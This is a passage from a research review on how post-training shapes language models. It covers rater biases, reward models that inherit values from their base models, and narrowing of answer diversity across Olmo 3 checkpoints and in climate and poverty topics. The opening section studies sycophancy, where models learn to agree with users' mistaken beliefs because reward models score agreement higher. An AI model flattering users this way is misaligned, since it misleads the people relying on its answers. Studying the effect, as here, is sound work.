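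The preference data themselves point more directly to raters. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference of this kind makes a trained model more sycophantic. They consider a user who holds a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. At the optimum,

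new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

Both averages are taken over the answers the model would have given before training, and sycophancy grows when the first is larger than the second. When the KL penalty is strong, this condition reduces to a comparison of mean rewards. When the penalty is weak, the highest-scoring answers dominate the averages, and the result can reverse. For example, if every correction has a reward of 0, nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of −0.1, and the tenth is especially charming and has a reward of 0.5, then agreeing answers have a slightly lower mean reward than corrections. Training at β = 1 makes agreement slightly less likely, but training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 15.

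The mean rewards depend in turn on the average of the raters' log-odds over pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correction. This average can go against agreement even if raters favour it in most pairs, as when they prefer it by 55 to 45 in nine pairs but reject it by 95 to 5 in the tenth. A few flagrant cases that raters strongly dislike can therefore stop their mild liking for flattery elsewhere from making the model more flattering, at least while the penalty is strong.

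Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions and, for each prompt, had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the correcting answers a higher one on the rest.

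These averages predicted behaviour in a second test, in which a fine-tuned model wrote several answers of its own to each prompt and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Picking from more answers made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one across the whole set of prompts. So preference training can reduce sycophancy on some questions and increase it on others, and a model's overall rate depends partly on which questions people ask. This can be measured on questions with a right answer, but the same preference for agreement can apply to political questions, where raters might reward support for whichever side the user favoured.

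Raters may reward agreement with a mistake because agreeing seems kinder or because they share the mistake. If sharing the mistake matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

### Who the raters are

Many preference datasets record little about the people who gave the ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was built to link ratings to each person's background and stated values. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and included samples meant to represent the UK and the US. Each participant started several conversations, some on any subject, some on their own values and some on a controversial matter. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message, and the participant scored each reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

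Raters' backgrounds affected the topics they raised as well as the scores they gave. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. When raters write their own requests, as they did in PRISM, who is recruited therefore affects which topics the reward model's training data covers. Most of these differences were modest, though. Only 11 per cent of the links between identity and topic were statistically significant after controlling for conversation type, and people from varied backgrounds discussed each topic.

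Models also ranked differently with different raters. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank. Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement will be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people produced noisy rankings.

In a further exercise they let small panels drawn from the US sample choose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative panels. All-white panels chose models that the whole sample rated higher on average than the representative panels' choices, but that suited non-white participants less well. Even the most popular model was the favourite of the people who saw it only 45 per cent of the time, so no panel could have pleased everyone. The panels chose between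 finished models, however, and Kirk and colleagues did not test what a model trained on each panel's ratings would learn.

PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset that covers the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India and contains many more judgements from each rater. The table shows both datasets alongside HH, an early dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

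| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters for narrowing. With one rater per prompt, nobody can tell whether a choice reflects a consensus or one person's taste.

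### Candidates too alike to choose between

A varied group of raters is of little use if the answers they compare are all of one kind. If someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement, for example, some raters would want an answer that draws on faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, the first group can't express its preference, and the data will look as if the raters agreed.

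Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how often this happens, using two scales from the long-running World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise physical and economic security, to values that emphasise self-expression. For each of 60 everyday requests, they prepared a response at each end of a scale and a balanced one. They then asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose among these and a default answer from Llama 3.3. Preferences within each country varied widely on both scales, but almost all the English answers from 21 language models were secular and self-expressive.

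The models' range covered an estimated 41 per cent of participants' preference scores. The main analysis leaves out every occasion on which a participant picked the default Llama answer, so this figure measures how much of the spread in people's values the models reproduce when people choose among the prepared responses, not how many people liked the models' answers. Models leaned less strongly towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

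This affects preference data, for which raters usually see at most four candidate answers. When a model wrote four answers independently, only 15 per cent of sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent included one expressing survival values. When the same kind of model wrote all four at once, with an instruction to represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent. The models could therefore express these values but rarely did so by default. Community Alignment uses this second method to produce its candidates.

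To see whether the difference affects training, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a GPT-4o judge compare answers to the opening requests from PRISM and always choose the one closer to a particular value, such as traditional values. They then trained Llama models on these choices. With independently written candidates, even the original ones from 21 different models, the trained models moved towards the chosen value little more often than chance. With the deliberately varied candidates, they did so in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The judge consistently favoured the chosen value in both cases, so the failure came from the candidates. Narrowing can therefore result from missing candidates as well as from the amplification of majorities. If a minority preference is absent from the data before preferences are aggregated, recruiting more diverse raters will not restore it.

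### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that the reward model keeps some of the language model's values. They examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each one a request such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. One developer had used the same preference data to train two reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favoured variations of "Freedom".

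Psychologists have compiled lists of words for agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, and communion, the forming and keeping of relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was of medium size and held across 54 versions of the request. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words. Gemma-based models had on average five for communion and none for agency, while Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3.

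The same split appeared in the probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions with no post-training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on the two base models, using identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and persisted when they varied the source and amount of data. Raters cannot have caused it, since both reward models learned from the same ratings.

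This complicates the prediction that shared preference data will make different developers' models alike. Two developers with the same data but different base models may end up with different rewards, which would keep their chatbots somewhat different. But if many developers build on the same base model, or use the same public reward model, its leanings spread to all their chatbots. The evidence comes from one-word answers to questions about the greatest or worst thing ever, so it is unclear how far these leanings shape longer answers, such as a paragraph on tax policy.

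In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score each possible answer to questions from US opinion polls, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they mostly agreed on which groups they matched best. They matched people from the American South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000 well. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably move the rewards towards that group's opinions.

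These rankings do not fit the simple explanation that raters teach models the politics of educated liberals, but they may partly reflect the method. A reward model that scores all the replies nearly equally produces nearly equal percentages, which will look most like the opinions of whichever groups are most divided. Groups with firm, one-sided opinions will seem badly represented even if the reward model ranks the replies in the same order as those groups would.

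*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the aims of making a model helpful, honest and harmless already include assumptions associated with left-leaning or liberal principles. If so, the instructions given to raters could produce a political leaning, whoever the raters are. The paper does not measure any reward models. To test its argument, someone would have to give the same raters different instructions and compare the resulting reward models.

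### Where people's ratings diverge

Reward models could also narrow the range of answers by scoring some acceptable ones too low. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this in open-ended requests, where many answers may be equally good. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers, far more per item than preference datasets usually contain. Raters often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. The researchers compared the average human rating with the scores of six highly ranked reward models and four AI judges.

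Both kinds of scorer matched human ratings less well when people rated answers about equally and when individual raters disagreed. Training at a low β would turn even a small reward gap between similarly rated answers into a large difference in how often the model gives them, although the raters expressed no such preference.

Some of the drop is to be expected. Selecting answers with similar ratings leaves less variation for a score to predict, so the correlation falls even if the reward model is no worse on those answers than on others. Where raters disagree, their average is also a less certain target. Jiang and colleagues got similar results with other ways of selecting answers, but those have the same problem. A later critique, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues' *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), disputes the paper's claims about how similar models' answers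 are and what would remedy it, but does not dispute these results on reward models and judges. The results support only the limited conclusion that a high score on a standard test of reward models does not guarantee that the model treats equally good answers equally.

### From ratings to a finished chatbot

A bias in preference data may not carry over to a deployed model. Developers mix many datasets, stop training early, adjust rewards and sometimes create preference pairs without using a judge's opinion, as with half of the pairs for Olmo 3. A model can also pick up a bias that didn't come from a judge's opinions, since those pairs made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

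The clearest demonstration is *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which tracked models' stances through training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, then applied preference training. Throughout, they asked the models about topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the neutral share of one Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training.

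Preference training on UltraFeedback usually changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which understates some of their own results. Support on the climate questions rose by 1 point with DPO but by 27 with SimPO, a variant with no reference model. The researchers attribute the generally small changes to standard preference datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers mostly express the same values, so comparing them does little to shift the model's stance. When they built pairs whose answers differed in values, preference training reshaped the model's stances, and the outcome depended on the algorithm.

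If both answers in each pair lean the same way on a political question, a dataset can therefore be one-sided without teaching a model to be. In UltraFeedback and some other datasets, the preferred answer tends to be the more predictable one, so the same comparisons that teach a model little about which side to take on immigration could still push it towards familiar wording.

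## The same models before and after post-training

Some developers publish checkpoints, the versions of a model that they save between stages of training. Researchers can give each checkpoint the same requests to find the stage where the answers become more alike. In these comparisons, finished models usually give much less varied answers than their base models. Much of this loss of variety can happen during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins.

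In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared summaries from fine-tuned models and from models that had also gone through RLHF. RLHF made the summaries less varied in wording and meaning, both when a model summarised one text many times and when it summarised different texts. However, they found no meaningful difference on general instructions, so the effect depended on the task. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning and reward-based training have different effects on the spread of a model's next-word probabilities and on the variety of its finished answers.

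Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether models can reproduce the differences between people's concepts. In an earlier experiment, participants picked the colour they most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", on two separate occasions. A person's two choices were closer to each other than to other people's choices, which suggests that people hold different associations. Murthy and colleagues gave ten open models the same task, simulating 150 participants by, for instance, describing a different person in each prompt. They also asked the models which of two animals, or two politicians, was more similar to a third. No model matched the diversity of the human participants, and preference-trained models were generally less diverse than the models they were paired with.

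Only some of the five model pairs isolate preference training. One pair compares the Llama 2 base model with the chat version, so differences between them also reflect fine-tuning. Another compares Mistral's instruction-tuned model with Zephyr, which a different developer trained from the same base. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from AI feedback.

### Three ways of training Olmo 3

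Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed account of where the loss occurs. They compared 13 checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model, taken from three lines of training that share a base model.

In the Think line, the developers fine-tuned the base model on reasoning text from two other models. For the Instruct line, which produces a chatbot that answers directly, they fine-tuned that model again on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. They then applied DPO and reinforcement learning to both lines. In the RL-Zero line, they skipped fine-tuning and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, producing six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

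Karouzos and colleagues tested every checkpoint on 15 tasks covering summaries, computer code, reasoning, general instructions, stories and questions about values. They usually took 500 requests per task and 16 answers to each, and removed the reasoning text so that they compared only the final answers. Two of their four measures, embedding distance and the Vendi score, track similarity of meaning. A third measures variety of wording by counting distinct sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for length. The fourth uses a classifier to estimate how often answers contradict each other.

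The table gives the average embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

In the Think line, fine-tuning removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety. DPO removed another 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning restored about the same amount. In the Instruct line, fine-tuning removed 38 per cent, DPO another 23 points and reinforcement learning another 5. The two lines ended with similar levels of variety, although their losses came at different stages.

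The 38 per cent for Instruct is a net figure. Instruct was built from the fine-tuned Think model, which retained only 38 per cent of the base model's variety. A second round of fine-tuning, on broader data, raised this to 62 per cent, and DPO then removed almost all of that gain. DPO removed over a third of the variety present when it began in the Instruct line, and about a tenth in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little left to remove from Think, because a model whose answers are already alike produces few unusual ones for DPO to make less likely.

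Several results differ from these averages. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, DPO increased the variety of Instruct's answers by a third, and reinforcement learning then almost halved it. In the Think line, reinforcement learning made answers more varied on most tasks, especially code and summaries.

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety on average. This is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning strong enough to make a useful chatbot would also preserve variety, because most of these models stayed close to the base model in quality too. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, about as many as the base model and far fewer than Think. When a language model judged their stories against the base model's, they won about half the time.

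### Converging meaning and varied wording

The loss was especially large on requests from PRISM, many of which concern values or controversial subjects. Embedding distance fell by 78 per cent in the Think line, almost all of it at fine-tuning. The Instruct line ended at practically the same level, although DPO accounted for more of its loss. The four measures give quite different impressions of the same answers:

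| PRISM requests | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| Vendi score, out of 16 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Variety of wording | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Contradiction score | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model are as varied as 4.6 entirely different answers, while 16 from either finished model are as varied as 1.6. Variety of wording, however, roughly tripled. Stories showed the same pattern, with embedding distance falling by 63 per cent and the wording score rising from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line. A finished model can put much the same content in new words each time, and a user who asks again may mistake the new wording for a second opinion. Some of the rise in the wording score may be due to the base model repeating itself within an answer, as base models often do at low temperatures.

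A contradiction score above 1 means that answers contradict each other more than they agree. Only Instruct scored below 1. Its answers to PRISM requests had therefore become alike in what they asserted as well as in their subject and treatment.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's habit of reasoning before it answers was making its answers more alike. They switched the reasoning off by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. On PRISM the embedding distance rose only slightly, from 0.091 to 0.102, which suggests that the narrowing comes from the trained weights. Their figures show that variety did return in summaries, although they conclude that it did not return on any task. On a set of Reddit posts, the distance between summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became worse. A judge preferred them to reference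 summaries 12.5 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent, so much of the variety that returned may have been poor summarising.

### Fewer errors and fewer kinds of correct answer

Part of the lost variety was mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and compared the embedding distance among all 16 answers with the distance among only the correct ones.

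| Base model to Instruct | Distance between all answers | Distance between correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following set constraints, such as a format) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 |

On IFEval, the overall distance and the distance between correct responses fell by almost the same amount, so errors explain little of the drop. On HumanEval, the overall distance fell by 0.318, but the distance between correct programs fell by only 0.032. The base model's programs had differed mainly because so many of them were wrong in different ways.

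Karouzos and colleagues estimate that genuine narrowing accounts for 83 per cent of the lost variety on IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent on the maths tasks, 38 per cent on MBPP and under 10 per cent on HumanEval. The averages in the table imply about 60 per cent for MBPP, so these estimates are rough.

The method also compares the models on different sets of problems, because the second calculation includes a problem only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model produced a correct program for only 14 per cent of HumanEval problems, so its figure for correct answers rests on a small and probably easy group. Easy problems tend to have fewer distinct solutions, which would make the base model's correct answers look more alike than they would on the full set, and the narrowing look smaller.

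The loss of variety among correct answers means a model gains less from attempting a problem several times and taking its most frequent answer, because similar attempts add less information. On a set of algebra problems, Think with its reasoning switched off and an RL-Zero model trained on maths were each right about 49 per cent of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers improved the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

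No such split is possible for PRISM, because its questions have no answer key. A judge model preferred the finished models' answers to the base model's in more than 90 per cent of comparisons, so most users would probably consider the change an improvement. But the judge compared single answers, so its preferences don't show whether the lost answers included reasonable positions that some people hold.

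### Fine-tuning, preference training and their data

The Think and Instruct lines used the same sequence of methods but lost variety at different stages, so the methods alone cannot explain when the loss occurred. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think learned from two models with related training, and its answers converged on theirs. Instruct's broader set of examples restored some variety before DPO removed it again.

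The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment on data. Instruct started from a model that had already narrowed, and its examples differed from Think's in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning and including calls to software tools. A direct test would require fine-tuning copies of one base model on sets of examples that differed only in their number of sources. Breadth of data also did little for the end result here, since Instruct finished slightly below Think.

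The composition of the preference data matters as much as the timing in judging whether RLHF makes chatbots monotonous. Olmo 3's DPO pairs were largely synthetic, so the model lost diversity at that stage without people choosing between answers, and without a separate reward model. Human raters' tastes could have contributed only indirectly, through the models that wrote or judged the answers.

Preference training may still have contributed to the loss of variety before Olmo 3's own DPO stage, because the models that supplied its fine-tuning examples had themselves been through post-training. If that training had narrowed their answers, Olmo 3 would have learned the same narrowness by imitating them, and it would appear as an effect of fine-tuning in a comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints. The 62 per cent loss shows when Think lost variety, but the original cause could be in another company's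 model.

A different test on the previous generation, OLMo 2, divides the effect more evenly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose at random between options with stated probabilities, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. They repeated each request 200 times and measured the error as half the sum of the gaps between the requested and actual shares. A model that always chose A would score 0.3 in this example. Averaged over five such tasks, the error rose at every stage:

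| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Fine-tuning and DPO each account for a little over two-fifths of the increase. In the same study, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model, although its developer describes fine-tuning it without RLHF. Further training on ordinary text did not raise the error. A version of Qwen2.5 that its developers trained on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions, had a slightly lower error than the original base model, while the instruction-tuned version had a much higher one.

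Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of fine-tuning. They subtracted the OLMo 2 base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then added different amounts of the difference to the base model. The error rose from 0.236 with none of the difference to 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 1.25 times the difference. Since they kept the prompts fixed, the change in weights must have caused the increase. But choosing A or B at random is an artificial task. It tests whether a model can vary its output on request, and a model that fails could still give a full account of a political dispute.

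### When the training data favour one view

In real pipelines, the training method and the data change together. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, avoided this by using different methods to train models towards the same one-sided preferences. They used short scenarios about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side and tracked both copies throughout training. They used fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

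All three methods narrowed the default answer. With fine-tuning, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data. The preference carried over to subjects left out of training, such as work and family, and to answers the models wrote in their own words. This happened even for copies whose base model had leaned the other way. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training can therefore produce the same kind of narrowing when their data favour the same view.

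Training also made the models harder to steer. Dierking and colleagues described the opposing value in the prompt and told the model to answer by it. The models could do this for either side at first, but did it less reliably as training continued, and a weaker KL penalty made the decline worse. In most multiple-choice failures, the model could also no longer identify the action that matched the described value. Only a small share were cases where the model could still recognise the matching action but didn't choose it. When writing freely, some models could still argue for a side that they no longer chose from a list, though further training reduced this ability too.

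The formula for the RLHF optimum does not predict this loss of steerability. These experiments show that training on one kind of request can change how a model handles another. But they put more pressure on the model than ordinary post-training does, because every example in the main runs favoured one side of a single dimension. Most developers mix many subjects and aims, and include examples that require the model to follow unusual instructions.

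### Contrary evidence and the choice of measure

Several studies appear to contradict the simple claim that RLHF reduces variety. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) examined 17 models, including four small ones trained for the study, and concluded that alignment training does not cause the familiar style of AI writing. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and compared how often they appear in model and human writing. Base models also departed from human frequencies, and the instruction-tuned versions did not depart significantly further.

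This conclusion rests on four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, only two of which had RLHF. Their average departure from human frequencies changed as follows:

| Pair | Change after instruction tuning | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (with RLHF) | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (with RLHF) | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | +138% | 0.46 |

Three of the four became much worse. The changes were too uneven across the 24 features for the test to rule out chance, but that does not show there was no effect. Mahapatra also did not measure output diversity. A model could use bullet points exactly as often as people do and still give the same opinion every time, or fill its answers with bullet points and list different arguments in each.

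Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) present a stronger challenge in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They argue that variety is worth having only among usable answers. They wrote 108 programming requests that specified the form of the input but left the program's purpose open. Every model wrote 32 programs for each request. The researchers ran the programs, treated any that crashed or returned nothing as invalid, and counted two programs as the same if they produced the same outputs.

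Preference-trained models were less varied than fine-tuned or base models when measured by embedding distance, which ignores whether a program works. The order reversed when the measure also required programs to work. To see how this can happen, suppose a fine-tuned model writes 12 working programs in 32 attempts, all different, and a preference-trained model writes 28 in 32 attempts, of which 16 are different. The preference-trained model repeats itself more, but a user who collects all 32 attempts gets four more distinct working programs from it.

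Shypula and colleagues found that, among working programs alone, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than fine-tuned ones. They scored higher on diversity when the measure also counted whether programs worked, because many more of theirs did. This advantage over fine-tuned models was large and statistically significant for models trained with reinforcement learning, but small and not significant for DPO alone. For stories, a language model judged both quality and similarity. Preference-trained models again scored higher on diversity when quality counted and lower when it did not.

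These results agree with the quality-control split for Olmo 3, where removing errors explained most of the lost variety on HumanEval. They matter to someone who wants many usable attempts, such as a programmer looking for ideas. A person who asks one question about immigration and reads one answer benefits from the higher quality but not from the larger collection of usable answers. Deciding what counts as a failed answer is also much harder for such questions than for code, where a program can crash. If a judge marks down unusual positions because it rates them as less well argued, a quality filter will hide the loss of variety that a researcher is looking for.

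Another way to judge whether a model is too uniform is to compare it with people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the average similarity of two answers to the same request and divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied.

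They tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On programming problems the typical ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than the people whose accepted solutions were the benchmark. On questions from three large social surveys, where the models answered for people with differing opinions, three of the four had ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, which means their answers were too uniform. A finished model can therefore be too varied in one kind of task and too uniform in another.

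Skobelev and colleagues did not compare these models with their base versions, so the ratios cannot show whether post-training reduced their variety. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on human answers, variety moved towards the human level, rising in models that had been below it and falling in those above it. Fine-tuning therefore does not inherently narrow a model's variety, which supports the view that Olmo 3 lost variety at that stage because of the text it was imitating.

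### Sampling temperature

Temperature can also change the result of a comparison. At temperature T, a model raises the probability of each next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at a temperature of 1, they have about 91 and 9 per cent at 0.6. Temperature has less effect in absolute terms when one token already has nearly all the probability. A split of 99.9 to 0.1 per cent at a temperature of 1 becomes about 97 to 3 at a temperature of 2.

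Running every model at a low temperature therefore reduces the base model's variety in particular, which can make post-training look less harmful than it is. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, and checked the effect by also running the base model at its recommended settings. The base model's embedding distance was 11 per cent lower at 0.6. With the recommended settings as the baseline, Think would have kept about 34 per cent of the base model's variety instead of 38, so the choice of temperature slightly understated the loss and cannot explain it.

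High temperatures cause the opposite problem, because they also make unlikely mistakes more common. A study that ignores quality can therefore make almost any model look varied by raising the temperature. In Shypula and colleagues' tests, the base model scored well on embedding distance but produced very few valid programs, and their combined measure fell when the temperature was too low or too high.

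Users also cannot recover all the lost variety by raising the temperature. Murthy and colleagues raised it to 1.5 and 2.0, and no model reached human diversity. In Jang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, the leading option was sometimes over a million times as probable as the next. They calculate that restoring a 70/30 split from such a gap would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allowed a maximum of 2.

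## Which topics and viewpoints gain or lose

Embedding distance and similar measures show how alike a model's answers are, but not which topics and views are missing. Two models could lose the same amount of variety but leave out quite different ones. To find out what readers no longer see, researchers have to name the topics and views and count how often each appears.

A view can lose influence because the model takes a stance against it or because the model leaves it out. These need separate tests because a model can do one without the other. For example, a chatbot can stay neutral on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre but never mention that the city could run more buses instead. Another can recommend the charge and still set out every objection to it. Researchers measure omissions by topic salience, which is how often a model's answers mention a topic, and usually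 measure stances with opinion questions.

### Climate solutions

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared the climate solutions that models mention before and after post-training. They used eight families of open models: two generations each of Gemma and Qwen, plus Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 3 and Apertus. From each family they took a base model with roughly 8 billion parameters, its post-trained version, and a much larger post-trained model. They wrote 64 versions of a request for a one-sentence description of a solution to the climate crisis, such as the "best" or "most promising" one. Each model answered every version 50 times.

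GPT-5 mini then picked out the key terms in each answer. The researchers grouped 12,000 of these terms into 48 topics, checking the groups by hand, and assigned the remaining terms to the topics of their closest neighbours. When they rechecked a sample, nearly nine in ten assignments were right. For each topic they fitted the equation

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = baseline + effect of model type + effect of family + effect of wording

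where p is the chance that an answer mentions the topic. The last two terms allow for families that favour certain subjects and for wordings that invite them.

Post-training made renewable energy and energy efficiency much more common. It made nuclear power rarer, along with "socio-political approaches" (terms such as collective action and political will) and "alternative economic systems" (from basic income to green finance). In one example, the Gemma 2 base model generated a call to transform society, starting from social and economic justice. After post-training, the output was a recommendation for renewable energy together with carbon capture and storage.

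Peter and colleagues report that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but this misreads their own estimate. The equation gives a log-odds ratio of 3.8 for the large post-trained models, and e^3.8 is about 45. That figure multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), and not the probability. The effect on the probability depends on how common the topic was to begin with:

| Share of answers mentioning the topic before | Share after | Times more likely |
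|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 31 |
| 5% | 70% | 14 |
| 20% | 92% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 98% | 2 |

A topic that already appeared in 20 per cent of answers could not become 45 times more likely, because its share cannot exceed 100 per cent. A rise from 20 to 92 per cent is still a very large change.

The figure of 3.8 also compares large post-trained models with small base models, so it combines the effects of post-training and size. Small post-trained models showed the same shift to a lesser degree. Even the comparison between models of similar size covers all of post-training, so the study cannot show how much of the shift came from preference training.

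### How the request shaped the result

Some of the change may reflect better instruction-following. Every version of the request asked for something "concrete", and installing solar panels is a more concrete proposal than systemic change. A post-trained model is more likely to follow that instruction and to keep to one sentence, although one of them, OLMo 3, took "concrete" to mean the building material and recommended a reinforced concrete building when asked how to survive climate change. The base models also received a different prompt, an unfinished text to continue. Some of their answers ran to several sentences, which left room for more topics.

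However, instruction-following cannot explain everything. Half of the requests were about surviving climate change or adapting to it. Renewable energy mainly limits future warming, so it is a poor answer to a question about living with the warming that occurs. Yet the post-trained Qwen 3 named a transition to solar and wind power as the best action "to survive climate change". This looks like a stock answer to any question about the climate.

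Peter and colleagues also tested four inexpensive models that were current in early 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. These mostly followed the same pattern, mentioning popular topics in nearly every answer to some requests and hardly ever mentioning alternative economic systems or socio-political approaches. But they mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often than the post-trained open models did, so the decline in mentions of nuclear power is not a general result of post-training. The developers have not released base versions of all four models, so outsiders cannot tell whether post-training increased mentions of nuclear power or whether they were common from the start.

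### Poverty and homelessness

To test whether the result was limited to climate change, Peter and colleagues repeated the exercise with requests about poverty and homelessness. They compared the eight base models with the large post-trained ones and sorted the key terms into 64 topics. The average distance between key terms fell from 0.71 in the base models to 0.59 in the post-trained ones. The table shows some of the topics that changed most and illustrates what each change would mean for a topic that the base models mentioned in 10 per cent of answers.

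| Topic | Log-odds ratio | Change in the odds | 10% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 3.3 | 27 times higher | 75% |
| Retraining for work | 2.4 | 11 times higher | 55% |
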